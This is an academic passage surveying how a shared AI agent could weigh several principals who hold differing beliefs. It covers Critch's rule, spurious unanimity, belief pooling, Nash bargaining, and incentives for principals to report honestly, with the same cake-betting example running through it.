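Recent work on multi-objective reinforcement learning gives all the objectives one model of the world. Wang (2026), in *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models*, shows how much data a learner needs to find a good policy for every possible weighting of several rewards. The amount grows only with the logarithm of the number of rewards, up to a limit set by the number of states. Principals who shared beliefs could thus collect data first and negotiate their weights later. *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026) allows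 each objective its own discount factor but uses the same transition probabilities for all. According to *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution* (2026), methods in this field learn either one policy for a fixed or sampled set of weights or several policies for different weights.

Language-model agents with several users take their weights from an organisation's rules. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, the user with more authority has priority when instructions conflict, and everyone counts equally when the agent schedules a meeting. In *Harness-MU*, Fan, Nie and Dai (2026) calculate each user's weight from their rank, so a chief executive has the same weight however accurate their forecasts are. Ordinary code outside the language model then enforces the priorities and permissions, which raised accuracy in following instructions by up to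 48.9 percentage points.

Paliskara and colleagues tested a single agent that coordinates for all its users. In one task, researchers share an overnight computing budget that is too small for all their jobs. With the model Claude Opus 5, the coordinator completed work worth 64% of the best possible total, compared with 30% for a team of separate agents that could message one another. In another task, a clinic has to fit in urgent patients, and the facts about each patient arrive over several calls. The coordinator succeeded in about 85% of cases and the team in 70%.

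The callers in the clinic know different things but don't hold incompatible beliefs, so the coordinator can combine their information. A test of belief-dependent weights would need users who still disagree after sharing what they know, and whose disagreement the agent can later settle. For example, two managers might disagree about which supplier will deliver on time and ask the same agent to place the orders.

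## Should being right about facts earn a principal more weight?

An agent that follows Critch's rule comes to serve whichever principal best predicted what it would observe. Good predictions don't make a person's wishes more important. Alice doesn't deserve a cake just because she guessed its colour, for example. The argument for the rule is instead that all the principals want it.

### The case for the rule

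Alice and Bob each expect 27 from the bet on the cake and 20 from an even split. Nobody has tricked them. Each knows what the other believes, has taken it into account, and still wants the bet. An engineer who rejects the rule has to explain to them why they can't make the bet.

Rejecting the rule can also prevent an agreement, which is why Critch cared about Pareto-optimality. He told Filan that a mediator who doesn't know the principals' outside options could treat them as random. Suppose Alice's and Bob's outside options are independent, and each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 30. An even split then beats both outside options with a probability of (20/30)², or 44%. The bet beats both with a probability of (27/30)², or 81%. If the principals are two states, this gap could determine whether they share one system or race each other, and Critch feared that such fragmentation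 could lead to war.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, Mongin (2015) denied that unanimous preferences always deserve respect. He imagined a poor, traditional country across a river from a rich, fast-changing one. An international organisation will pay for a bridge if the poor country's people want it. Some of them hope that the neighbour's goods and visitors will sweep away their way of life, which they consider backward. The others love that way of life and think the bridge will only make it a little more convenient, because their country is too small to interest the neighbour's businesses. Everyone wants the bridge, but Mongin claimed that their agreement gives the organisation no reason to build it.

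His argument concerns an outside observer, such as a policy-maker, who has to rank the options on society's behalf. She needs reasons for her ranking, and a bare preference isn't a reason, so she must look at why people prefer what they do. In a case of *spurious unanimity*, where people agree on a choice only because they disagree about both facts and values, their reasons conflict, so the observer has no basis for endorsing or opposing the choice.

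*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives another example. Two gentlemen may fight a duel, and either can back out. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to no duel, and −5 to losing, which is fatal, so he prefers to fight if he puts his chance of winning above 5/6. Each puts his own chance at 85%, so he expects a utility of 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10 from the duel.

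If an agent for both men only had to decide whether to arrange the duel, it would do so under Critch's rule for any starting weights, because each man prefers the duel. Yet their utilities will add up to −4 whoever wins. If they shared any belief about who was stronger, at least one would back out.

Mongin showed that in Savage's framework any difference in beliefs, however small, is enough to produce spurious unanimity, provided that people rank some outcomes in opposite ways. Suppose Alice thinks the cake is 90% likely to be red and Bob thinks it is 80% likely. The robot can add a spinner that lands on "yes" 59% of the time. Alice then puts the chance of a red cake and a "yes" at 53%, and Bob puts it at 47%. Both therefore prefer giving Alice the cake if it is red and the spinner lands on "yes", and giving it to Bob otherwise, to the reverse arrangement.

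People often trade because they differ, but they can differ in tastes or in beliefs. In their 2014 paper on betting, Gilboa and colleagues compare two trades that the same equations describe. In one, Alice likes apples twice as much as bananas, Bob likes bananas twice as much as apples, and they swap fruit. In the other, Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, Bill thinks there is a one-third chance, and they bet a dollar on it. The trades differ because Alice can't be mistaken about liking apples, while at least one of Ann and Bill must be wrong about oil.

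Mongin's objection is weaker against two people who sign a contract for themselves. He distinguished the Pareto principle, which concerns what people prefer, from the principle that a people's joint decisions are legitimate, and he didn't think spurious unanimity seriously threatened the second principle. So Alice and Bob may still buy a robot that bets. But a regulator can't treat their signatures as proof that the deal is good, and the citizens of two states can't treat their governments' signatures as proof either.

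Mongin also applied his argument to cases without uncertainty. In another version of the story, everyone knows that the bridge will end the old way of life and make poor people's lives easier. One group wants only the first effect and the other only the second, but both support the bridge because each thinks the effect it wants outweighs the one it doesn't. He held that their agreement is spurious too. This goes too far, because it would discredit every compromise in which each side accepts something it dislikes to get something it wants. Nobody need be mistaken about the bridge, since its effects are known, whereas in the duel at least one man is overconfident.

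### Critch's reservations

In an interview with Filan, Critch illustrated his worry with the service that was recording them. In his example, he cares about privacy and assumes the company is careful, but Filan knows it isn't. Both like the plan to record. Critch then discovers that someone has recovered his neighbours' conversations from faint sounds in the recording. He agreed to cooperate only because he was willing to bet on a false belief, and might have refused if he had known more. With a shared agent, a principal could lose a bet like this every second.

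The example departs from the theorem's assumptions because Critch doesn't know what Filan believes, but real negotiators often wouldn't know each other's beliefs either. When asked how his research could make the world worse, Critch described someone simply running the formula. People would sign up because the agent looked great by their own beliefs, and those whose beliefs were wrong would lose badly. He thought this was unlikely, but perhaps the most likely way for the idea to do great harm.

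He also considered it a major shortcoming that the framework treats people as ideal Bayesians, who change their beliefs only when they observe something. Real people also change their minds by thinking. A principal who signs before she has thought things through may therefore lose weight in the agent's decisions because of beliefs she would have given up after another week's reflection.

Critch called this a trade-off between fairness and cooperation, and had no theorem for how to balance the two. We can see the trade-off in the cake example if the robot tosses a weighted coin to decide whether to carry out the bet or split the cake evenly. The outside options are random, as before.

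| Chance that the robot carries out the bet | What each owner expects | Chance that both accept the deal | What the loser of the bet can expect | What the two get in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 44% | 20 | 40 |
| 50% | 23.5 | 61% | 10 | 35 |
| 100% | 27 | 81% | 0 | 30 |

As the chance of betting rises, both owners find the deal more attractive, but it delivers less in total and leaves the loser worse off.

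Filan replied that people already live with institutions that reward knowledge. When two people trade a share, the one who knows more about its future value has an advantage, and most people seem to accept this. The stock market is stable, and it probably leaves most people better off than their alternatives would.

Critch disliked the claim that most people accept the market, because such claims can silence dissent. If someone tells a room of 30 people that everybody is clearly happy to meet at 6 a.m., the objectors may keep quiet. He cited the Occupy Wall Street protests as a revolt against a world in which 1% of people use their resources to predict better and so gain even more. He had worked in finance and did not want to abolish the stock market, but he complained that it "heaps resources on to people who are good at predicting it".

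Filan pointed out that someone who knows nothing about individual companies can grow reasonably wealthy by buying an index fund, which holds a share of the whole market. Critch answered that nobody becomes a billionaire that way. A principal who forecasts the group's weighted average, as Carol does with the red cake, gets something similar from a shared agent. But a stock market can grow in value, while a principal can gain weight only if another loses it. With only two principals, this safe course is open only to one who agrees with the other about everything the agent will see.

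Critch could also imagine a future in which people have a right to informed trade, as they now have a right to education. Filan objected that informing everyone fully could take an enormous amount of communication. Critch agreed that it would take a lot of work but thought the position was defensible.

### Counting only agreement based on shared beliefs

Economists have proposed several ways to keep most of the Pareto principle without endorsing duels. In the 2004 paper, Gilboa and colleagues require a group to be indifferent between two options when all its members are, but only if the options depend on events to which everyone gives the same probability. This condition leads to summed utilities and averaged beliefs.

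The weighted sum follows directly from Harsanyi's theorem, because options whose probabilities everyone agrees on are ordinary lotteries. The averaging of probabilities is more surprising, since the condition applies only where the principals already agree. The proof starts with an event that Alice and Bob both consider 50% likely. Each is indifferent between winning a prize if it happens and winning the same prize if it doesn't. The group must be indifferent as well, so it must also consider the event 50% likely.

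Suppose Alice gives two other events, $F$ and $G$, 90% each and Bob gives them 10% each, but the group gives $F$ 60% and $G$ 50%. A combined event occurs if a fair coin lands heads and $F$ happens, or if it lands tails and $G$ doesn't. Alice gives this event (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5, and so does Bob. The group gives it (0.6 + 0.5)/2 = 0.55, which contradicts the previous step. The group's probability for an event can therefore depend only on its members' probabilities for that event. A similar argument shows that it must be a weighted average of them, though some weights could be negative without a stronger condition.

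A robot built this way, like any pooling robot, never chooses the bet on the cake. A similar agent for the two gentlemen would value the duel at −2 no matter who it expected to win, so it would not choose the duel.

The restricted condition still respects some agreements that it shouldn't. Mongin described an urn of mostly black balls from which two people each privately draw a ball and then put it back. An observer asks each person how likely it is that they drew an even number of white balls between them. Suppose 10% of the balls are white and both people draw a white one. Each thinks the other probably drew a black ball, which would make the number odd, so each puts the chance of an even number at 10%. Averaging their answers also gives 10%. But anyone who had drawn a black ball would have answered 90%, so the observer can work out that both balls were white and that the number is certainly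 even.

Pivato and Tchouante call this problem *complementary ignorance*, where people agree on a probability only because each is missing what the other knows. It wouldn't arise between principals who met Critch's assumption of common knowledge, because the two people would both change their answers to 100% as soon as they heard each other's.

### Deals that a shared belief could justify

Gilboa and Schmeidler returned to the problem with Larry Samuelson in 2014. Their test, *no-betting Pareto*, has two parts. Everyone affected must prefer the new option $f$ to the old option $g$ by their own beliefs. There must also be a single probability $p_0$, which nobody need actually hold, such that

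$$\mathbb{E}^{p_0}[U^i; f] > \mathbb{E}^{p_0}[U^i; g] \quad\text{for everyone affected.}$$

Alice and Bob each prefer the bet to an even split only when they are more than two-thirds sure of their own colour. No shared belief can make both of them that sure, so the bet fails the test.

Gilboa and colleagues also proved that a suitable $p_0$ exists exactly when, for every set of weights on the people affected, the weighted sum of their utilities is higher under the new option in at least one state of the world. With equal weights, the bet has a lower sum than the split for either colour, which rules it out. An engineer who knows everyone's utility functions can run this check without knowing their beliefs.

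The test allows some deals between people who disagree. In one of their examples, Agnes has an idea for a company that needs $1 million and would make $10 million if it succeeded. She puts the chance of success at 90% but can't bear the risk. Barry puts it at 30% but is willing to put up the money for half the profit. They would still want the deal if both believed the chance was 90%, so it passes. By the same standard, two states could share the risks of a project even if one was much more optimistic than the other.

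The test also doesn't recommend splitting the cake. Given their own beliefs, Alice and Bob both prefer the bet, so the split isn't an improvement on it either. The test leaves the two options unranked, and the robot needs some other reason to choose between them.

Qu (2017), in *Belief-Consistent-Pareto Dominance*, found a loophole. Alice and Bob disagree about the filling of a $90 pillow. Alice thinks it is probably polyester, and Bob thinks it is probably feathers. They agree that there is a 10% chance of goose down, which would make the pillow a limited edition that they could resell for $150. In that case, they will share the cost and the proceeds. Otherwise, they have to cut the pillow open to see what is in it, and the loser pays for the pillow and gives the winner $10.

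Each expects to gain $1 on average. The deal passes the no-betting test because both would also want it if they shared the belief that goose down was, for example, 70% likely. But both actually think the chance is 10%. Qu therefore requires the shared belief to match people's actual beliefs wherever those agree. At 10%, the pair would lose a combined $75 on average, so the deal fails Qu's test.

Another way to prevent such far-fetched justifications is to consider only averages of people's actual beliefs. *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) calls an allocation *belief-neutral inefficient* if it is inefficient under every weighted average of people's beliefs, and *belief-neutral efficient* if it is efficient under all of them. In an earlier presentation, Brunnermeier and colleagues illustrated the problem with another pillow. The economist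 Joseph Stiglitz was 90% sure that its filling was natural, and Robert Wilson, who wrote about syndicates, was 90% sure it was artificial. They bet $100 and split the $50 cost of replacing the pillow, which they had to cut open. Each expected to gain $55, but together they were certain to lose $50.

For the cake, this criterion gives a clearer result than the no-betting test. If red is 90% likely, as Alice believes, the bet is worth 27 to her and 3 to Bob. A robot that ignored the colour, gave Alice the whole cake 70% of the time and split it evenly otherwise would be worth 27 to her and 6 to Bob. A similar alternative exists for every probability between 10% and 90%, so the bet is inefficient throughout that range, while the even split is efficient. Always giving the cake to the same person is also efficient, so the criterion still doesn't determine how to divide it.

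It also assumes that the truth lies between the owners' beliefs. Gilboa and colleagues doubt this, because if each person may be wrong, they may all be wrong in the same direction. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) builds on the belief-neutral criterion to study how a planner should choose a belief when she fears that everyone's beliefs are distorted.

### Pooled beliefs that must keep up with evidence

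An agent that averages its principals' beliefs has to decide what to do when new evidence arrives. Dietrich reworked the duel to show how this can go wrong. The second man may be stronger or weaker than the first, or he may have a better weapon, in which case he wins. He is reckless and assigns a utility of 0 to losing. The first man gives a 5% probability to the second being stronger, 85% to his being weaker and 10% to his having a better weapon. The second man's probabilities are 15%, 15% and 70%. Both then learn that there is no better weapon. The table shows the value that a group with equal weights assigns to the duel, where a value above zero means that the group wants the men to fight.

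| How the group forms its belief | Chance that the first man wins, before and after the news | Value of the duel, before and after the news |
|---|---|---|
| Averages the men's current beliefs each time | 50%, then 72% | −0.75, then −0.19 |
| Averages once, then applies Bayes' rule | 50%, then 83% | −0.75, then 0.08 |
| Pools geometrically | 50%, then 80% | −0.74, then 0.01 |

The first two methods lead to opposite decisions after the news, although they start from the same average. A group that re-averages can't keep to a plan it made in advance, and others can exploit it with a series of bets.

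*Geometric pooling* avoids the conflict. The group multiplies its members' probabilities for each state $s$, after raising them to powers $v_1$ and $v_2$ that add up to one, and then rescales the results to sum to one:

$$\mathbb{P}^0(s) \propto \mathbb{P}^1(s)^{v_1} \times \mathbb{P}^2(s)^{v_2}.$$

Bayes' rule also only multiplies probabilities and rescales them, so the group ends up with the same beliefs whether it pools before or after updating on new evidence. Dietrich requires the group to maximise expected utility, to update by Bayes' rule, to change its preferences smoothly as its members' preferences change, and to respect unanimous indifference when all members share the same beliefs about everything. He proved that such a group must add its members' utilities and pool their beliefs geometrically, unless there are exactly two possible states.

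Critch's rule avoids the conflict by changing the weights instead. Dietrich's group can't do this, because its preferences at any time depend only on its members' preferences at that time, not on what each member predicted earlier.

For the cake, geometric pooling with equal powers gives red a probability of 50%, and the robot splits the cake. But the result can depend on how finely an engineer divides up the possibilities. Suppose the robot distinguishes crimson from scarlet. Alice gives crimson 80% and scarlet 10%, while Bob gives them 1% and 9%. Each still gives red the same total, but the pooled probability of red falls to 38%. An ordinary average would have stayed at 50%. Geometric pooling also gives each principal with a positive power a veto, because if any one of them gives a state zero probability, the group does too.

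### Separating values from beliefs

Pivato and Tchouante argue that how much each person's interests count is an ethical question and what to believe is a factual one, so the same theorem shouldn't settle both. Their solution relies on events whose probabilities hardly depend on anyone's opinion. Alice may expect the cake to weigh 800 grams and Bob 900, but both will give a probability very close to 50% that the sixth decimal digit of its weight is even. Their probabilities get closer at later decimal places. The mathematician Henri Poincaré used this idea in 1912 to explain why people with different beliefs can agree about the odds on a roulette wheel, and economists call it *almost-objective uncertainty*.

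Pivato and Tchouante apply the Pareto principle only to gambles on such events, in the limit where disagreement vanishes. If everyone prefers one gamble to another in that limit, the group must not have the opposite preference. If everyone ranks at least one pair of lotteries the same way, the group meets this condition exactly when its utility function is a weighted sum of its members' utility functions, with no negative weights. The condition doesn't restrict the group's beliefs.

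The colour of the cake isn't almost objective, so the robot doesn't have to follow the owners' agreement to bet on it here. With equal weights, the robot splits the cake whatever it believes about the colour. Its beliefs do matter on laundry days, and an engineer could take the chance of rain from a weather service instead of from either owner. If she prefers to use the owners' beliefs, she could adopt a separate condition from Pivato and Tchouante. It covers options with only two possible outcomes, which everyone ranks in the same order, and it again makes the robot's beliefs a weighted average of the owners' beliefs.

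These repairs mostly assume that each person has a single probability for each event. Gilboa and Samuelson, in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, later argued that their no-betting test might be too narrow for people without such single probabilities. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, studied people who consider a range of probabilities reasonable. These people call one option at least as good as another only if it is at least as good under every probability in the range, so they often reserve judgment. Kurata and Nakamura first tried the principle that if nobody judges $X$ to be at least as good as $Y$, the group shouldn't either.

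The principle fails even when everyone has the same range of probabilities. Suppose Alice and Bob both think the chance of a red cake is somewhere from 10% to 90%. Neither can call the even split at least as good as the bet, because the bet is better for Alice if red is 90% likely and better for Bob if red is 10% likely. Under the principle, the robot therefore can't rank the split above the bet. Yet with equal weights the split scores higher whichever colour the cake is. The owners agree only because each is thinking of a different end of the same range, so their unanimity is spurious even though their beliefs don't differ.

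Kurata and Nakamura proved that when tastes are varied enough, a group can satisfy this principle only by ignoring the tastes of everyone but one member, or by counting only members who all hold the same single probability. They then restricted the principle to choices where people's tastes over the relevant outcomes don't conflict. This excludes the bet on the cake, so the robot can split the cake. If one member thinks a probability of 60% is reasonable and another thinks 30% is, the restricted principle requires the group to treat some weighted average of the two as reasonable. The same applies to every other combination of their probabilities.

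### An agent its owners would want to replace

An agent with pooled beliefs and fixed weights divides the cake roughly as a well-meaning outsider would want, but Alice and Bob would both like to replace it with one that bets. They may not need to replace it, because they can let it split the cake and sign a side contract under which Alice hands over her half if the cake is green and Bob hands over his if it is red. Each then expects 27 again. Pooling therefore prevents the bet only if the principals can't make it elsewhere, or if somebody stops them.

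The law can stop two people from fighting a duel, but no comparable authority governs two powerful states. If their shared agent refuses a bet that both want, they may decide not to share an agent. Whether an outsider should offer them the bet anyway depends on how bad it would be if they didn't share one.

Suppose she thinks the bet is pure waste and that both principals overrate their outside options, which are random as before. If a deal on the even split goes through, it delivers an average of 20 per principal, but it has only a 44% chance of acceptance. The bet delivers an average of 15, with an 81% chance. If she thinks that going it alone is really worth $v$ to each, she should compare

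$$0.44 \times 20 + 0.56v \quad\text{with}\quad 0.81 \times 15 + 0.19v.$$

The bet is the better offer if $v$ is below about 9. So she should offer the even split if the principals would manage fairly well apart, and the bet if she expects a ruinous race.

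## Setting the starting weights, reporting beliefs and keeping the agreement

Suppose Alice and Bob decide to buy the robot that bets. They still have to choose its starting weights and tell it what they believe, and each has to trust the other not to unplug it once the cake arrives.

### Choosing the starting weights

Critch's theorem allows any starting weights, including all the weight on one principal, so it doesn't help in choosing them. For a single cake, the choice makes little difference, since the robot makes the bet whenever Alice's starting weight is between 2/11 and 9/11.

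Over many decisions, the starting weights matter more. Suppose the robot divides a cake every day, and the first cake is red and the second is green. The two observations cancel out, so the running weights return to their starting values. The robot then splits the second cake if Alice's starting weight was 0.5, but gives her all of it if her starting weight was 0.8.

The owners can instead bargain over expected utilities and work back to the weights. What each can demand depends on their outside option. In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed maximising the product of the two parties' gains,

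$$(x-d^1)(y-d^2),$$

where $x$ and $y$ are Alice's and Bob's expected utilities from the deal, and $d^1$ and $d^2$ are their outside options. He proved that no other rule meets four conditions: the result is Pareto-optimal, parties in identical positions get the same, utility scales don't matter, and removing options that the parties would not have chosen changes nothing. Because scales don't matter, the owners needn't agree on them first. If Bob multiplies all his utilities by 10, every product becomes 10 times as large and the best point stays the same.

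When neither owner has an alternative, Nash's solution is the bet. Suppose Alice could buy a small cake of her own, worth 23 to her, while Bob still has no alternative.

| Policy | Alice's utility (gain) | Bob's utility (gain) | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bet | 27 (4) | 27 (27) | 108 |
| Fair coin toss between the bet and the policy below | 28 (5) | 22.5 (22.5) | 112.5 |
| All to Alice if red, split if green | 29 (6) | 18 (18) | 108 |

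The weights that go with Nash's solution are inversely proportional to the gains:

$$\frac{w^1}{w^2}=\frac{y-d^2}{x-d^1}=\frac{22.5}{5}=4.5.$$

Alice's starting weight is therefore 9/11, or about 0.82, compared with 0.5 when neither owner had an alternative.

At exactly 9/11, all three policies in the table tie, so the weights alone don't make the robot toss the coin. The simplest remedy is to order the robot to toss it. Critch's idea of adjusting the utility functions to curve the edge between the two corners can't work in his model if utility depends only on outcomes. The robot has a finite number of policies without randomness, so the attainable shape is a polygon whatever numbers the owners attach to the outcomes. The edge can curve only if the robot's score depends on the probabilities it uses. For example, an engineer could add a bonus of 0.01 times the entropy of each choice, a measure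 of how unpredictable it is. The bonus is never more than 0.007 units. With it, a starting weight of 9/11 makes the robot give Bob a whole green cake half the time, and a weight of 0.8172 makes it do so about 75% of the time.

Nash's solution is only one view of a fair deal. Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, compare it with maximising the total and with doing as much as possible for the worse-off party. All three lead to the bet if neither owner has an alternative. If Alice can buy her own cake, and we apply the criteria to gains, they come apart:

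| Aim | Alice's expected utility | Bob's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Largest total gain | 27 | 27 |
| Largest product of gains | 28 | 22.5 |
| Largest gain for whoever gains less | 29.6 | 6.6 |

Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately to follow such criteria and found that agents with different criteria often failed to cooperate, even though both would have gained. Agents that could switch between criteria did better, but this also made them easier to exploit. People can fail to agree in the same way before they build a shared agent. One reviewer of the paper by Desai and colleagues doubted that people would accept a Pareto-optimal policy that favoured the other side, since they often prefer a fairer but less efficient deal.

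### What the principals could get apart

For many principals, the outside option is an agent of their own. The experiments by Paliskara and colleagues suggest roughly how well that works. In the task with the shared computing budget, separate agents running on Claude Opus 5 completed work worth 7% of the best possible total when they could not message each other, compared with 30% when they could. Larger groups did worse, and with Claude Sonnet 5 the share of agents that ever did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. When groups of users ordered food or booked trips together, a coordinator honoured one user's special request about twice as often as separate agents did.

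Better rules closed much of the gap between separate agents and a single coordinator, and sometimes reversed it. In the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told each separate agent to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from other callers and book before ending the call. With Opus 5, this raised the separate agents' success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%. The coordinator, which did not get these instructions, succeeded 84.3% of the time. In the computing task, teams of four and eight beat the coordinator once they had a leader that ranked jobs by value.

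A principal who expects separate agents to be well organised therefore has a better outside option than one who expects them to be disorganised, and can hold out for a larger weight. But these figures are group totals, and Nash's formula requires each principal's own result. The users also had no reason to attack one another, whereas rival states might.

A principal may also lie about the outside option. Critch gives the example of Alice exaggerating hers so that Bob will agree to give her a higher weight. If neither owner really has an alternative but Alice convinces Bob that hers is worth 25, Nash's formula moves the deal from the bet to the policy worth 29 to her and 18 to him. If both claim 28, no policy meets both claims, and they give up a bet that both would have accepted.

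Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no bargaining procedure fully solves this problem. In their theorem, a buyer and a seller each know privately what an object is worth to them, and it isn't certain in advance that a sale would benefit both. If trade is voluntary and unsubsidised, no procedure guarantees a sale whenever the buyer values the object more. Suppose Bob wants Alice's dryer, and each one's valuation is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100. The best procedure completes a sale only if Bob values the dryer at least $25 more than Alice does, so it misses 44% of the sales that would have benefited both. People negotiating over a shared agent also have private outside options, so they should expect some mutually beneficial deals to fail.

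### Aumann's theorem and the trade in information

The running weights change only when principals disagree about what the agent will observe. A theorem that Robert Aumann published in 1976 seems to allow little such disagreement. It applies to two people with a *common prior*, meaning that they would hold the same beliefs if they had the same information. If their present probabilities for an event are also common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal.

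To see why, suppose it is common knowledge that Alice gives a red cake a probability of 90% and Bob gives it 10%. Let $M$ be the set of situations compatible with their common knowledge. In every situation in $M$, Alice's information leads her to 90%, so the average over $M$, weighted by the prior, is also 90%. The same reasoning with Bob's information gives an average of 10%. But Alice and Bob have the same prior, so the two averages must be equal, which contradicts the assumption that their probabilities differ.

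In practice, talking would bring their beliefs together. Suppose both began at 50%, then Alice heard a tip for red and Bob heard an independent tip for green, each from a source that is right 90% of the time. When they share these tips, the tips cancel out and both return to 50%. They would then rather split the cake than bet on it.

Critch told Filan that both of Aumann's assumptions are far from true of people. People have different priors because they have different genes, cultures and educations. He thought that if the theorem requires a score of 1 for common knowledge, real people might reach 0.3. He imagined two people arguing about whether the public should have privacy from AI systems. After some time, they trace their disagreement to a prediction about whether people without privacy would become distressed, and go home satisfied. But neither has checked what the other means by distress,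 and one of them may count sweating a little as distress.

Filan replied that people can also revise their priors by reasoning, for example by learning a new rule of inference, and so might settle differences that evidence alone would not.

Critch's doubts about common knowledge also apply to his own theorem, which assumes that the principals have finished reacting to each other's beliefs. He proposed a market in information to bring them closer to that point. If Bob knows something that Alice doesn't, she might accept a lower starting weight in return for hearing it.

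Suppose the robot also has to dry Alice's clothes, which Bob doesn't care about. The dryer is worth 6 to her, and the line is worth 10 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains. She thinks rain is 50% likely, so she expects 5 from the line and prefers the dryer. Bob has seen a forecast that she trusts completely. If he shares it, the robot can use the line in dry weather and the dryer in rain, which gives her an expected 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8. The forecast is therefore worth 2 units to her. In return, she could accept a 2/9 chance that the robot replaces the bet on the cake with a policy that splits a red cake and gives Bob a whole green one. That policy is worth 18 to her and 29 to him. She would lose 2 units in expectation, but he would gain only 0.44. Shifting weight is an inefficient way to compensate Bob here, and both owners would do better if Alice paid him money.

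It is harder to get principals to share information about the cake itself. While Alice is 90% sure of red, Bob expects 27 from the bet. If he has good evidence for green and convinces her, they both become 90% sure of green, the robot splits the cake, and he expects only 20. The rule therefore gives Bob a reason to withhold the facts that Alice most needs. Critch hoped that institutions governing powerful AI would share information before they settled on a policy, perhaps with a small reward for those who had it first. Bob's reward would have to be worth at least 7 units.

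Critch also suggested letting each principal state how their beliefs would respond to the other's, and then looking for a stable pair of beliefs. If Alice settles halfway between 90% and whatever Bob believes, and Bob settles halfway between 10% and whatever Alice believes, the only stable pair is about 63% and 37%. Neither is then sure enough to want the bet. But if each adopts the other's belief, any shared number is stable, and the method doesn't determine which to use.

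### Would the principals report their beliefs honestly?

Critch ranked honest reporting as the second hardest of the six problems he left open. The cake example shows that the rule doesn't always prevent cheating. Another reviewer of the paper by Desai and colleagues had thought the rule already "eliminates the problem of cheating", because the agent favours whoever's stated beliefs predict best.

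Suppose the starting weights are equal, Bob is honest, and Alice, who is 90% sure of red, reports 50%. After a red cake, the robot multiplies her utility by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and Bob's by 0.05. Her running weight is 0.83, and she gets everything. After a green cake, the multipliers are 0.25 and 0.45, her running weight is 0.36, and the robot splits the cake. By her real beliefs, she now expects

$$0.9\times 30 + 0.1\times 20 = 29$$

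instead of 27. Bob's expected utility falls from 27 to 18. Any report between 20% and 55% would have worked equally well.

The lie pays because Alice needs a running weight of only 2/3 to win a red cake, and honesty would give her 0.9. By understating her confidence, she still wins if the cake is red and loses less if it is green. Bob can do the same:

| | Bob honestly reports 10% | Bob reports 50% |
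|---|---|---|
| **Alice honestly reports 90%** | 27, 27 | 18, 29 |
| **Alice reports 50%** | 29, 18 | 20, 20 |

In this table, Alice and Bob each do better by lying, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If both lie, the robot detects no disagreement and splits every cake, so the owners lose everything they had gained by choosing a robot that bets.

The reviewer's reasoning works better in large groups. Suppose the robot can cut the cake anywhere and utility is logarithmic, so each principal's share equals their running weight. After a red cake, Alice's share is $wp/m$, where $w$ is her starting weight, $p$ is the probability she reported and $m$ is the weighted average of everyone's reports. If she is one of thousands, her report barely affects $m$, so she does best by maximising $0.9\ln p + 0.1\ln(1-p)$, which peaks at 0.9, her true belief. If Bob is the only other principal,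 her report makes up half of $m$, and her best report is about 0.63.

Lying also becomes riskier if a rival's beliefs are nearly right and the robot keeps dividing cakes. If 90% of cakes are red, as Alice believes, and Bob says 80%, an honest report from Alice moves the log odds towards her by an average of 0.04 nats per cake, while a report of 50% moves them towards Bob by 0.33.

Principals have a reason to tell the opposite lie to a robot that pools their beliefs. In *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules*, Chambers, Echenique and Hayashi (2024) consider a planner who averages a group's probabilities to decide how to invest. The members know one another's beliefs, but the planner doesn't, so each member has a reason to exaggerate. Suppose Alice thinks an event is 60% likely and Bob thinks 40%. By reporting 80%, Alice raises the average from 50% to her own 60%. Bob responds by reporting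 0%, Alice then reports 100%, and the average returns to 50%.

A different rule could make honesty the best strategy, but Bahel and Sprumont (2020) proved in *Strategyproof Choice of Social Acts* that such a rule must make one member of the group a dictator if it is always Pareto-optimal ex ante. They study groups whose members report both beliefs and values. A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can ever gain by misreporting either one. The result covers rules that have to work for any beliefs and values the members might have.

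Alice and Bob have better choices if they give up Pareto-optimality. One of Bahel and Sprumont's rules would give Bob control of a red cake and Alice control of a green one, unless both ask to swap. With their actual beliefs, both ask, and the result is the bet. Neither can gain by lying. But every strategyproof rule that respects unanimous wishes must choose somebody's favourite outcome in each state of the world, so this robot never splits a cake. If Alice and Bob were only 60% sure of their colours, the swap would give each of them 18, but both would prefer the 20 from an even split.

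Similar limits apply to people who lie about their values. Alice could multiply her stated utilities by five, which would have the same effect as raising her starting weight from 0.5 to 0.83. Many AI developers train language models on human comparisons between pairs of answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that one dishonest rater can, in the worst case, make the result of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad by overstating a preference about a feature that nobody really cares about. The paper also proves that any strategyproof method with $k$ raters achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible total welfare in the worst case.

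Their remedy estimates each rater's values separately and takes the median, which one extreme report can't move far. Under further assumptions, this method is approximately strategyproof and approaches the best policy as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow. It gives two owners little protection, because the median of two numbers is their average, which one extreme report can move far.

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, come closer to Critch's rule. They adjust raters' weights over time to favour the most accurate, and show that this makes honest feedback worthwhile. But as Kleine Buening and colleagues point out, the raters in that model care about the system's estimate of what people prefer, not about what the trained system then does. Alice, unlike these raters, cares about what the agent does with the cake.

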